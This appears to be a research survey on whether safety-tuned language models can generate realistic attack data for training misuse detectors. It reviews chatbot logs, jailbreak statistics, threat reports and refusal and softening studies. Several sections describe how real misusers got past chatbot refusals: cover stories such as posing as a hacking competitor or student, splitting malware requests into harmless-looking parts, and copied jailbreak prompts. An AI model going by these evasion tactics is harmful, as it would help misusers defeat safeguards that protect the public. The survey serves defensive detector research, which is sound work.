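# Whether safety-tuned models can supply realistic attack data for training AI defenses

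## Detectors, attack data and the claim in question

A misuse detector is a program that reads what passes through an AI system and flags whatever looks harmful. Developers add detectors because chatbots and AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) do not always refuse requests for help with fraud, malware or weapons. An input detector reads the user's message. An output detector reads the model's answer and can stop it before the user sees all of it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers. Some were guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and others were general-purpose chatbots instructed to act as judges. A probe is a much smaller detector, a classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally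 while it processes a text.

Guard models and probes learn from labelled examples, and they need harmless ones as well as harmful ones. A detector trained only on questions about explosives and recipes for cake would probably flag a chemistry student's questions. For this reason, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, added ordinary documents, charts and diagrams to the training data of NVIDIA's guard model. Forms and scanned pages still cause most of its false alarms, because they can look like private records. Harmless material is easy to find, but harmful examples, here called attack data, are harder to obtain.

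### Why developers generate attacks

Real misuse is scarce in ordinary traffic and awkward to handle. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 messages, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75%, or about 180, were jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. "Toxic" is a broad label, and a developer worried about one narrow danger would have found far fewer examples, perhaps none. Users had been told that their messages might be redistributed, but the researchers still had to remove personal details. Because some could remain, the researchers labelled the messages themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers.

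Law and ethics also limit what attack data people can collect or write. Singh and colleagues generated attacks for kinds of harm where examples are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. Waibl and colleagues wrote requests by hand for most of their harm categories but declined to do so for harm to minors. They also found few public collections of harmful answers, which they considered appropriate because working instructions should not be shared. Records of agents' actions raise similar problems. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark made of such records, describes collecting real ones at scale as expensive, sensitive and dangerous.

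Some attacks have no past examples to collect. A company's detector may have to catch abuse specific to its own product. *GRAID* (2025) points out that public datasets do not cover such abuse, and that it may not even look harmful in other settings. New kinds of agent also create new risks, so the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) had to extend its list of risks to cover malicious instructions planted in code repositories and agents that bypass an approval step. A developer who generates data can describe a new threat and have examples the same day. This is part of the appeal of methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are detectors trained on data that a model generates from written rules.

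The practice predates the current chatbots, and early results were mixed. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI's researchers added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to their training data. The average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that rewards finding rare cases without false alarms. Adding a much larger and noisier synthetic batch, twice the size of their labelled dataset, made performance worse. They already had plenty of good human-labelled data and suspected that the noise was the cause.

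### Who writes the attacks

The generator is the model that writes the examples, and it can be safety-tuned or helpful-only. Most publicly available models are safety-tuned, meaning that after pretraining them on large amounts of text, the developer trained them further to refuse harmful requests or soften the answer. A helpful-only model is a developer's internal version without that safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model optimised for helpfulness and not for harmlessness. Developers still make these models; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

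Outsiders rarely have access to such a model, but they can get an uncensored model, a publicly shared one whose refusal behaviour somebody has removed or never trained in. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 of these on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, excluding repackaged copies. The count covers only models whose safety behaviour somebody deliberately changed.

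The three names describe a model's training and do not guarantee how it behaves. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model and still had to filter inadvertent refusals out of its output. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored generator and noticed that its harmful answers kept some hedges, which disappeared only when a second model paraphrased the answers. So a comparison between a safety-tuned generator and one of the others is between a more cautious model and a less cautious one that may still refuse or hedge.

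### The claim, link by link

The worry about generated attack data is a chain of three statements:

1. Safety tuning distorts the attacks that a generator writes, so that they differ from what real misusers write.
2. A detector trained on those attacks learns the distortion.
3. As a result, the detector's recall on real misuse, the share of attacks it catches, falls.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others hold. Safety tuning might distort the attacks a model generates. For example, the model might write every request in a stiff, formal register or keep stating the attacker's bad intentions, where a real fraudster would just ask for a payment reminder. But with good prompting and a filter that removes failures, a safety-tuned model might still produce usable attacks. To settle this, researchers need to compare generated attacks with real ones, and to compare generators that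 differ in safety tuning and as little else as possible.

Even a large distortion in generated attacks may not affect the detector. If the attacks are oddly polite but the detector classifies by topic, the politeness does no harm. Developers can also try to remove the distortion. Waibl and colleagues paraphrased their synthetic requests and answers because they feared that each generator leaves a recognisable fingerprint. Whether a distortion matters has to be tested on trained detectors, since a detector may not use a difference that a reader can see in the text.

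The last step is the one that matters in practice, and it is the hardest to test because it requires examples of real misuse. A detector may have learned superficial patterns and still catch most real attacks, for instance if those attacks are cruder than the generated ones. It may also do badly on real misuse for reasons unrelated to safety tuning, such as training examples that are old, in the wrong language, or about the wrong crimes. Establishing the claim therefore requires showing that a less cautious generator, given the same task, would have led to a better detector, and a drop in recall outside the laboratory is not enough to show this.

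*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a small experiment in which uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. The researchers kept the 184 rewrites that an automatic moderation service still judged harmful. They found no significant difference in how chatbots responded to the real and synthetic versions inside a harmless task such as translation. But the models were rewriting real posts, so they did not have to invent the content. The moderation service had also screened both the original and the rewrite in each pair, which removes the cases a detector would find hardest. And the experiment did not test how well a detector trained on the rewrites would do. The result is modest evidence that an uncensored model can preserve what matters in a real post, and little evidence of how a safety-tuned model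 would do starting from nothing.

### What the generator has to write

"Attack data" covers four quite different products, and the claim may hold for one and fail for another.

The simplest kind of attack data is a harmful request. The generator writes a question or an instruction as a user would, usually a short one. This requires only knowledge of how somebody would ask for the harmful thing, not how to do it, so a safety-tuned model may well comply. The greater risk is that it will phrase requests in ways no real person would.

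Safety tuning teaches a model not to produce harmful responses, so a safety-tuned model asked to write them may refuse, add warnings or leave out detail. *Libra* (2025), a project to build a guard model for Chinese, used a standard instruction-tuned model to write the harmful requests in its dataset. For the responses, it also used base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned as assistants, to ensure that enough were unsafe.

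To produce a whole conversation, the generator has to write both sides and develop the attack over several turns. The user might start innocently, meet a refusal and then try another approach. Each message may be harmless when read alone. A generator that writes realistic single requests could still get this wrong, by making the attacker reveal their intent in the first message or give up after the first refusal.

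For agents, the attack data are records of actions, which contain the task, the agent's plans, the tools it used and what those tools returned. Records in *ATBench* average about nine turns. Researchers make these records in two ways. In *RePolicy* (2026), a language model writes the entire record, inventing even the tools' replies, and the researchers filter out inconsistent records. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead let agents carry out tasks in tool environments and labelled each record partly by which tools the agent had called. They built their training data from 5,288 records.

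Running the agent for real gives more believable tool output, but the agent must then do the harmful thing, and safety tuning can end the record early. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In Sun and colleagues' tests without a guard, an agent based on GPT-5.1 refused 77% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs for agents, while one based on the open model Qwen3-32B refused 11%. The tests weren't meant to generate data, but anyone collecting records of completed harm from GPT-5.1 would have had to discard most of the runs. In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is innocent and the attack is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, so the agent is tricked into causing harm rather than knowingly helping with it.

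### How to measure a detector

Recall is the fraction of attacks a detector catches. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors score each input and flag those that score above a threshold. A developer can therefore raise recall by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false positive rate.

Because misuse is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless messages than attacks. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 messages are attacks, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 attacks and also flags 999 harmless messages, more than ten for every attack caught. Developers differ in how many false positives they tolerate. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the detectors that guard Claude Fable 5.1 against misuse in hacking, and accepts that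 they block some benign work.

AUC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all users. A detector with a high AUC can therefore have poor recall at the threshold a company sets.

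All of these figures depend on the data used to train and test the detectors. Distribution shift is a difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of one such shift by training the same small language model on different data. The model's recall on their chatbot messages was 37% after training on a mixture of six earlier datasets, drawn from sources such as social media, and 69% after training on their own chatbot messages.

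The second figure comes from a same-source test, in which the test examples come from the same collection as the training data. Such tests tend to overstate how well a detector works. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect by training probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. This means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.4%. Part of the explanation is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained none, so a probe could score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Pooling the scores of separately trained probes may also lower the AUC, but accuracy fell on individual datasets too, by between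 1 and 25 points on the six where Fomin could compare.

### How a wrong mix hides a weakness

A test can mislead even if every attack in it is realistic, simply because it contains the wrong proportions. Overall recall is an average over types of attack, weighted by how common each type is:

R = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that belong to type i, and rᵢ is the detector's recall on that type.

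Take an invented example. A detector catches 95% of overt attacks, which state their purpose, and 40% of concealed ones, which do not. The test data are 90% overt:

R = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

The developer reports a recall of 89.5%. Now suppose that only 30% of real misuse is overt:

R = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

The detector is unchanged, but it now misses 435 of every thousand attacks, compared with the 105 expected from the test. With two types of attack, the gap between these figures is the difference in the overt share multiplied by the difference in recall, here 0.6 × 0.55, or 33 percentage points. If either difference is zero, there is no gap, so an unrepresentative mix of attacks in the test doesn't distort the miss rate of a detector that catches both types equally well.

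Benchmark designers make such choices openly. Waibl and colleagues, for example, included only unambiguous requests in their dataset and gave each harm category the same number of examples. This keeps the labels clear and the comparison between products fair. But the best systems' detection rates of 93–96% on harmful content apply to that mix of requests, and could be lower on a mix with more disguised ones.

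If a generator writes mostly overt attacks, it can both weaken the detector and hide the weakness. The detector trains on few concealed attacks, which may be why its recall on them is only 40%, and a test set from the same generator contains too few of them to lower the average much. Reporting recall separately for each type would reveal the problem, provided the generated concealed attacks resemble real ones. Estimating recall in use from these figures also requires the share pᵢ of each type in real misuse, which can only come from observing what real misusers do.

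## What public records show about real misuse

Some records of real misuse are public, but only the logs that researchers have released from free chatbots contain whole conversations. AI companies also describe some of the accounts they ban, and one study traces the uncensored models that criminals build on.

### Logs of free chatbots

The roughly 10,000 Vicuna messages that Lin and colleagues sampled are only the openings of conversations. Two later logs include whole conversations and are about a hundred times larger. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public set of a million conversations that visitors to a free website had with 25 models between April and August 2023. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who were given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to let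 the researchers publish their chats.

The share of these conversations counted as harmful depends on the detector. OpenAI's automatic moderation service flagged at least one message in about 5% of the LMSYS conversations (54,427). Zheng and colleagues expected the true figure to be higher, because they had found many harmful conversations that the service missed. Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors on WildChat. At least one detector flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic.

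Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged in WildChat and 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But these tools detect offensive content. The LMSYS figures cover sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, with no category for fraud or malware. A polite request for help with a fake bank website would probably count as ordinary traffic, so the logs may well contain unlabelled requests for help with crime.

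Zhao and colleagues found that many of the people who tried to jailbreak WildChat's models copied prompts circulating online word for word. The seven most prominent prompts appear 9,845 times in total, and only 211 users account for the 3,903 uses of the most popular one. Their success varied widely, with one drawing a toxic answer 16% of the time and another 71%. In their Vicuna sample, Lin and colleagues noticed that chatbot users ask questions or give instructions, whereas people on social media tend to state their views directly. A harmful request to a chatbot can therefore be worded in a friendly way.

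The logs are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that people attempt jailbreaks more often on anonymous public sites than on commercial platforms, and that malicious users often keep their successful jailbreaks private. Rates also vary between models on the same site. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from Zheng and colleagues, 3% of conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, a safety-tuned model, contained a flagged user message, compared with 23% for Vicuna-33B, which had no safety training. Perhaps people seeking harmful answers chose the models that gave them, or perhaps a few heavy users skewed the figures. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and they warn that the topics may not reflect real-world use.

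WildChat-4.8M, an expanded release, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in traffic late in that period and uses only conversations from before September 2024. The cleaner part of the public record is therefore more than two years old and consists mostly of conversations with models that few people would choose today.

### Are real jailbreaks complicated?

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed 2,224,629 conversations to find out whether jailbreaks are more elaborate than ordinary conversation. They combined both large logs with four smaller collections: a set of volunteer-written chats, ChatGPT conversations from a sharing site, and conversations from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

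The study sorted the conversations by toxicity score. If both the user and the model scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak (36,288 cases). If only the user did, it counted as a failed one (73,941), and everything else counted as normal. For a sample of 103,981 conversations, the study then computed twelve measures of complexity, including message length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, how far a compression program could shrink the text, and how predictable it was to a small language model.

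With so much data, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the researchers relied on a measure of size, Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

X is the value for a random item from one group and Y the value for a random item from the other. If the groups are alike, δ is 0, and if every item in one group exceeds every item in the other, δ is 1 or −1. It converts to AUC by the formula AUC = (1 + δ)/2. Creo and colleagues treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference was in length, with δ = 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. A detector using only length would therefore have an AUC of about 0.60, which is close to guessing. The other two exceptions, vocabulary and compressibility, tend to change with length, so all three may reflect the same small difference.

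The complexity of users' messages in WildChat also stayed flat over time. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users reach a practical limit, though they add that researchers or other advanced actors might exceed it.

This finding is limited because the study defines jailbreaks by toxicity, regardless of intent. It counts sexual role-play as a successful jailbreak if the model goes along with it, but treats a calm request for malware or a clever jailbreak in inoffensive language as normal. The comparison group could therefore include the most sophisticated attacks. The study does show that toxic messages to chatbots are generally written as plainly as other messages, so a generator that produces ornate, theatrical attacks is probably misrepresenting real users. But plain wording is weak evidence that generated attacks are realistic, since the study's twelve measures of complexity barely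 distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

### What banned users had asked for

Company threat reports cover much of what toxicity scores miss, such as hacking, fraud and covert propaganda. The requests they describe often look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who was refused when he asked for malicious code directly, so he asked for separate components that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of translating texts, modifying code or building a website. Its investigators look for patterns in an account's behaviour because a single message often isn't enough to identify misuse.

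Other misusers lied about who they were. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked actor who received a safety response from Gemini, then claimed to be playing in a hacking competition and got help. The actor reused the excuse for other work. An Iranian group posed as students working on a final project or a paper. Google notes that the competition questions would have been benign from a real competitor.

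That remark implies a problem for anyone generating attack data. If the same words are an attack from one person and homework from another, a realistic example of an attack is also a realistic harmless message. A detector given only the message cannot tell the two apart, however good the generator is. It would need the rest of the conversation, the account's history or an agent's actions.

The reports from 2026 describe even more routine requests. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), malicious users, like everyone else, most often ask for help with research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers propagandists who wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for batches of short, colloquial comments, political cartoons and edits to their own work reports. They also had ChatGPT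 extract usernames and remove links from text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based buyer who was evading export controls and asked for supplier lists, quote requests and tender documents.

An Iranian actor in the same report made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten. Safeguards worked less well when the actor split the project into ordinary web-development tasks over several sessions. Anthropic says in its discussion of biology that openly malicious actors are often less sophisticated, since more capable ones can present their work as legitimate research.

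These cases suggest that refusals partly shape how people misuse a safety-tuned chatbot. People may ask directly, get refused, and then ask for a smaller piece or give a cover story. A generator that writes one self-contained harmful request per example captures only the first attempt. People misusing a model that never refuses would have less reason to disguise their requests, so an attack that is realistic for one system could be unusual for another.

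*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, with 13,873 observed actions matched to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) had sought help with developing malware, but only 54 had used the model to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. The median account used 16 techniques. The most dangerous people often used a similar number but differed in how they chained the steps together. 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, an agent for programming. Realistic attack data for this kind of misuse would consist largely of long records of an agent's work rather than lists of harmful questions.

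These public records cover only misusers who were caught. Detectors and investigators presumably find clumsy misusers more easily, which would make the record look cruder than misuse as a whole. The choice of what to publish has the opposite effect. Anthropic presents its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says that they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Nobody outside the companies can tell which bias is larger. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and may involve several AI models.

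### Misuse that no company sees

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer has no log of it. To estimate the scale of this, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped how 17,104 language models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from known training datasets. Starting from 1,218 models they had labelled as uncensored, they trained a classifier to infer the status of the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models, and all 84 they picked at random for testing were uncensored. The count is more than three times the 3,471 from 10a Labs, at least partly because it includes models that never had safety training. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose base model with over 19 million downloads, so the download figures are weak evidence of crime.

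Evidence of actual use comes from the applications built on these models. The researchers found 52 such services on the web, 229 open-source applications on GitHub, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. The listings mainly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Some experienced forum members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale. The researchers treat sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious in general, although only some of it is illegal. They identified which services exist but had no record of what customers typed.

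Google's 2025 report is one of the few public records of the requests attackers send to models. Russian state hackers used malware that ran on a victim's computer and queried an open model for commands to gather system information and copy documents. Its prompts were fixed and matter-of-fact, with no cover story or stated purpose, and an IT administrator might write something similar when backing up a machine.

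### Red teamers and people with real aims

Real misuse is hard to observe, so researchers often use red teaming as a stand-in. Creo and colleagues, for example, included the DEF CON events in a study of conversations "in the wild". Those events supplied 3.5% of the full collection but a much larger share of the sample, because the researchers aimed to draw equally from all six datasets.

Red teamers and misusers have different goals. A red teamer has usually succeeded once the model produces something it shouldn't, and can stop there, while a fraudster needs an email that fools the victim and may spend an hour adjusting its tone. A malware developer whose activity OpenAI reported returned to the same code across several conversations, which isn't necessary to show that a safeguard failed. A red teamer can also name the harm openly without fearing a ban or a police investigation.

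Some evidence suggests that the setting affects how people write. Zheng and colleagues compare their log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, with an Anthropic dataset, partly made up of red teaming, for which 143 people wrote all the prompts. The Anthropic prompts average 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 70 in the log. Many of them are harmless requests, so the gap is about hired writers in general rather than red teamers. Conversation length also differed more between the two DEF CON events (δ = −0.45) than any measure differed between jailbreaks and normal conversations. The events drew on the same community a year apart, and changes in the task or the rules may explain the difference.

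### What "realistic" can mean

People who call attack data realistic may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

**Similar wording** means that the generated attacks read like real ones. A researcher can train a classifier to tell the two apart, and an AUC near 0.5 is a pass. Zhao and colleagues used another method to compare chat datasets. They trained copies of a language model on opening messages from different datasets, then measured how well each copy predicted the messages in the others. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

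NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. A low score means that the text was predictable. With attack data, the meaning of a high score would depend on which attacks the model was trained on. If it was trained on generated attacks and real ones get a high score, the generator is missing things that people write. A high score in the reverse test means that the generator is producing things that people don't write.

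**Coverage** means that every type of real attack appears somewhere in the data. The NLL measures this only roughly because it is an average, so leaving out a rare type may barely change it. Checking the data against a list of known types is better, as long as the list is complete.

**Correct proportions** means that each type is as common in the data as in real misuse. If pᵢ is the share of type i in real misuse and qᵢ its share in the generated data, the distance between the two mixes is

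D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the examples within each type are realistic, recall measured on the generated mix can differ from recall on real misuse by at most D times the gap between the detector's highest and lowest recall across types. In the earlier example of overt and concealed attacks, D was 0.6 and the gap was 0.55, which gives the same 33 percentage points.

**Usefulness** means that a detector trained on the generated data works on real attacks. The natural baseline is a detector trained on the same number of real examples, with both detectors set to the same false positive rate. The generated attacks don't have to resemble real ones, as long as the detector learns the right distinctions from them.

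A dataset can pass one of these tests and fail another. A thousand copies of the seven prominent WildChat jailbreaks would have realistic wording, since real people sent exactly those words, but would cover only seven attacks. A dataset with one example of each technique that Guru and colleagues recorded would cover all of those techniques, but its proportions would be badly wrong. Moving through a breached network would count for as much as writing malware, which more than ten times as many accounts attempted.

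Matching the proportions of real misuse can even make a training set worse. A random thousand of the WildChat messages that OpenAI's service flagged would include about 885 sexual ones, leaving about 115 for all other kinds of harm combined. A developer worried about violent threats would do better with a set that deliberately over-represents them. A training set can also be only partly useful. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, caught 80% of the jailbreaks sent to Vicuna, but only about a fifth of the messages it flagged were toxic.

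A test of whether safety-tuned models can supply useful attack data applies only to the kinds of real misuse in its test set. Public logs can supply plenty of sexual role-play and copied jailbreaks. For fraud, hacking and propaganda, the best test data are the conversations behind the companies' threat reports, but the companies have published only summaries and a few quoted lines.

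## How safety tuning changes the attacks a model writes

Safety tuning could distort generated attacks in several ways. The model may refuse, which leaves a gap in the data or puts a refusal in place of an attack. It may comply but write something milder than a real misuser would. Its attacks may also be too similar to one another. Researchers have documented all of these faults, but mostly by comparing models that differ in much more than safety tuning. This makes it hard to tell whether safety tuning caused them.

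### Refusals

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 155,380 prompts to eight models to build training data for hate speech detectors. Each prompt described a character and asked for a short monologue with that character's positive or negative views of one of 34 identity groups. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automatic judges labeled it hateful.

| Generator | Prompts answered | Hateful share of answers | Hateful texts (approximate) |
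|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 820 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1,220 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3,950 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 18,240 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 16,870 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 18,510 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 21,320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 28,830 |

The last column follows from the other two. Llama produced about 35 times as many hateful texts as Claude 3 Haiku from identical prompts. The three commercial models at the top of the table wrote 20% of all the texts but only about 5% of the hateful ones. The open models also have some safety tuning (Meta, for example, safety-tunes the chat versions of Llama), so "safety-tuned" covers very different degrees of caution. A developer can also fill gaps in one model's output with another's. Zhang and colleagues pooled the output of all eight models, aimed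 for 1,000 hateful texts about each group, and averaged 992.

A refusal does more damage if it stays in the dataset, because if the developer labels each example by what the prompt asked for, the refusal is labeled "harmful" and the detector learns to flag refusals. Keyword filters catch obvious refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran a second filter for subtler cases, such as answers with disclaimers or a general discussion of hate speech in place of the requested monologue. The second filter caught another 8.6% of outputs, ranging from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude.

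How much a leaky filter matters depends on how often the generator refuses. If the generator complies with a share c of prompts and the filter misses a share m of refusals, then refusals make up this share of the remaining data:

(1 − c)m / (c + (1 − c)m)

If the filter misses one refusal in ten, refusals make up 4% of the remaining examples at GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate and 42% at Claude 3 Haiku's. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this problem because their judges labelled each text by its content, so a refusal that the filter missed would normally be labelled harmless.

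Models sometimes refuse even when the task is benign. In *SynthDetoxM* (2025), Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues had nine open models take toxic posts written by people in German, Spanish, French and Russian and rewrite them as inoffensive ones. The models still refused some requests, and the researchers trained a classifier to remove those refusals. The refusals occurred in the harmless half of the data, but they suggest that an offensive subject can trigger a refusal whatever the purpose of the task. Such refusals can also be very rare. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model produced 70,041 paraphrases of sentences containing sensitive language and refused outright only 232 times, or 0.3%.

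Some researchers who need harmful answers avoid tuned models altogether. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) needed 1,000 unsafe answers for an experiment on how updates change a model. They took them from a base model because instruction-tuned models already avoid giving such answers. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty getting harmful answers when they built a guard model that grades answers by severity. They add that even a developer who obtains a harmful answer has little control over its severity.

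Older models can cause the opposite problem. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, took some of its answers from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied so often that the dataset had too few refusals. The researchers had another model write 5,200 refusals and redirections to make up for the shortage.

### Softened attacks

A generator that answers a prompt may still not produce a usable attack. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered similar shares of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, but Qwen's answers were almost five times as likely to be hateful. Half of the prompts asked for positive views, so no generator's answers should be close to 100% hateful, but this applies equally to all eight generators. Softening the content therefore seems to be a separate effect from refusing the prompt.

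The comparison has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini a hate rate of 3.6% here, but elsewhere in the paper they report 21.3% and 6.8% for characters from their two sources. Those rates cannot average to 3.6%, so one set of figures must be wrong or describe different texts. The three commercial generators also served as judges, and a model may be lenient towards text like its own. But Gemma had both roles too, and its rate was as high as that of the other open models. The models differ in size, training data and maker as well as safety tuning.

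The most detailed study of softening, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chatbots can play fictional villains. The researchers sorted characters from existing stories into four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. The test set has 200 characters at each level. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, then continued the story in character.

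A language model then listed everything in the performance that did not fit the character and gave each fault between 1 and 5 points. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

Here D is the sum of the points, Dₘ is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns of dialogue. Longer dialogues earn a small bonus because they offer more chances to go wrong.

Averaged over all models, paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, and villains score only slightly lower than egoists. The pattern held whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the part. Letting models reason first did not help. Villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

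Among villainous traits, models did worst at portraying hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, with average penalties of 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. Penalties were slightly lower for malice (3.42) and manipulativeness (3.39). Yi and colleagues attribute the poor performance to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. But the penalties differ little between traits, and loyalty, which safety training would not be expected to suppress, had a higher penalty in villains (3.74) and a penalty of 3.43 even in paragons.

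The study by Yi and colleagues gives only limited evidence that more heavily safety-tuned models are worse at playing villains. Its villain ranking has 18 entries, with some models listed both with and without reasoning. GLM-4.6 came first with 2.96, and the four Claude entries came 10th, 12th, 14th and 16th, with scores from 2.56 to 2.48. Yi and colleagues treat the Claude results as evidence that safety tuning hurts performance because Claude models are known for strong safety tuning. But they did not measure safety tuning, and Qwen3-Max came last with 2.33. The drop in score from flawed but good characters to egoists was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.1, close to the average of 0.43. Grok 4 (0.56) and Qwen3-Max (0.65) had larger drops. The study also has no pair of models that differ only in safety tuning.

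Villains may simply be harder to write, because a deceitful character says one thing and wants another, and the writer has to keep track of both. The scoring could also contribute to the gap between paragons and villains. Four extra turns of dialogue add 0.6 points, as much as the whole gap, so a model loses points if it cuts a villain's scene short.

Yi and colleagues also noticed that models often replace subtle manipulation with open aggression. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits. If the same happens in attack data, the attacks would be too blatant rather than too mild. For example, a generated fraudster might lose his temper where a real one would stay friendly, which would make the generated attack easier to detect.

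Fiction is only a rough guide, though, because the misusers in company threat reports mostly asked for things like troubleshooting, translation and ordinary code, and a model can write such requests without portraying an immoral character. The study matters more for attack data that requires deception over many messages, such as a scammer manipulating a victim or a user building up a cover story. For this kind of data, the low scores for egoists are more worrying than those for villains, because fraudsters are usually selfish and calculating rather than sadistic.

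Softening also occurs without safety tuning. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, put tweets through an automatic paraphraser, and a classifier then labeled far fewer of them hateful. One paraphrase had dropped the insulting word. Developers who paraphrase their attack data to hide the generator's fingerprint, as Waibl and colleagues did, risk softening it too.

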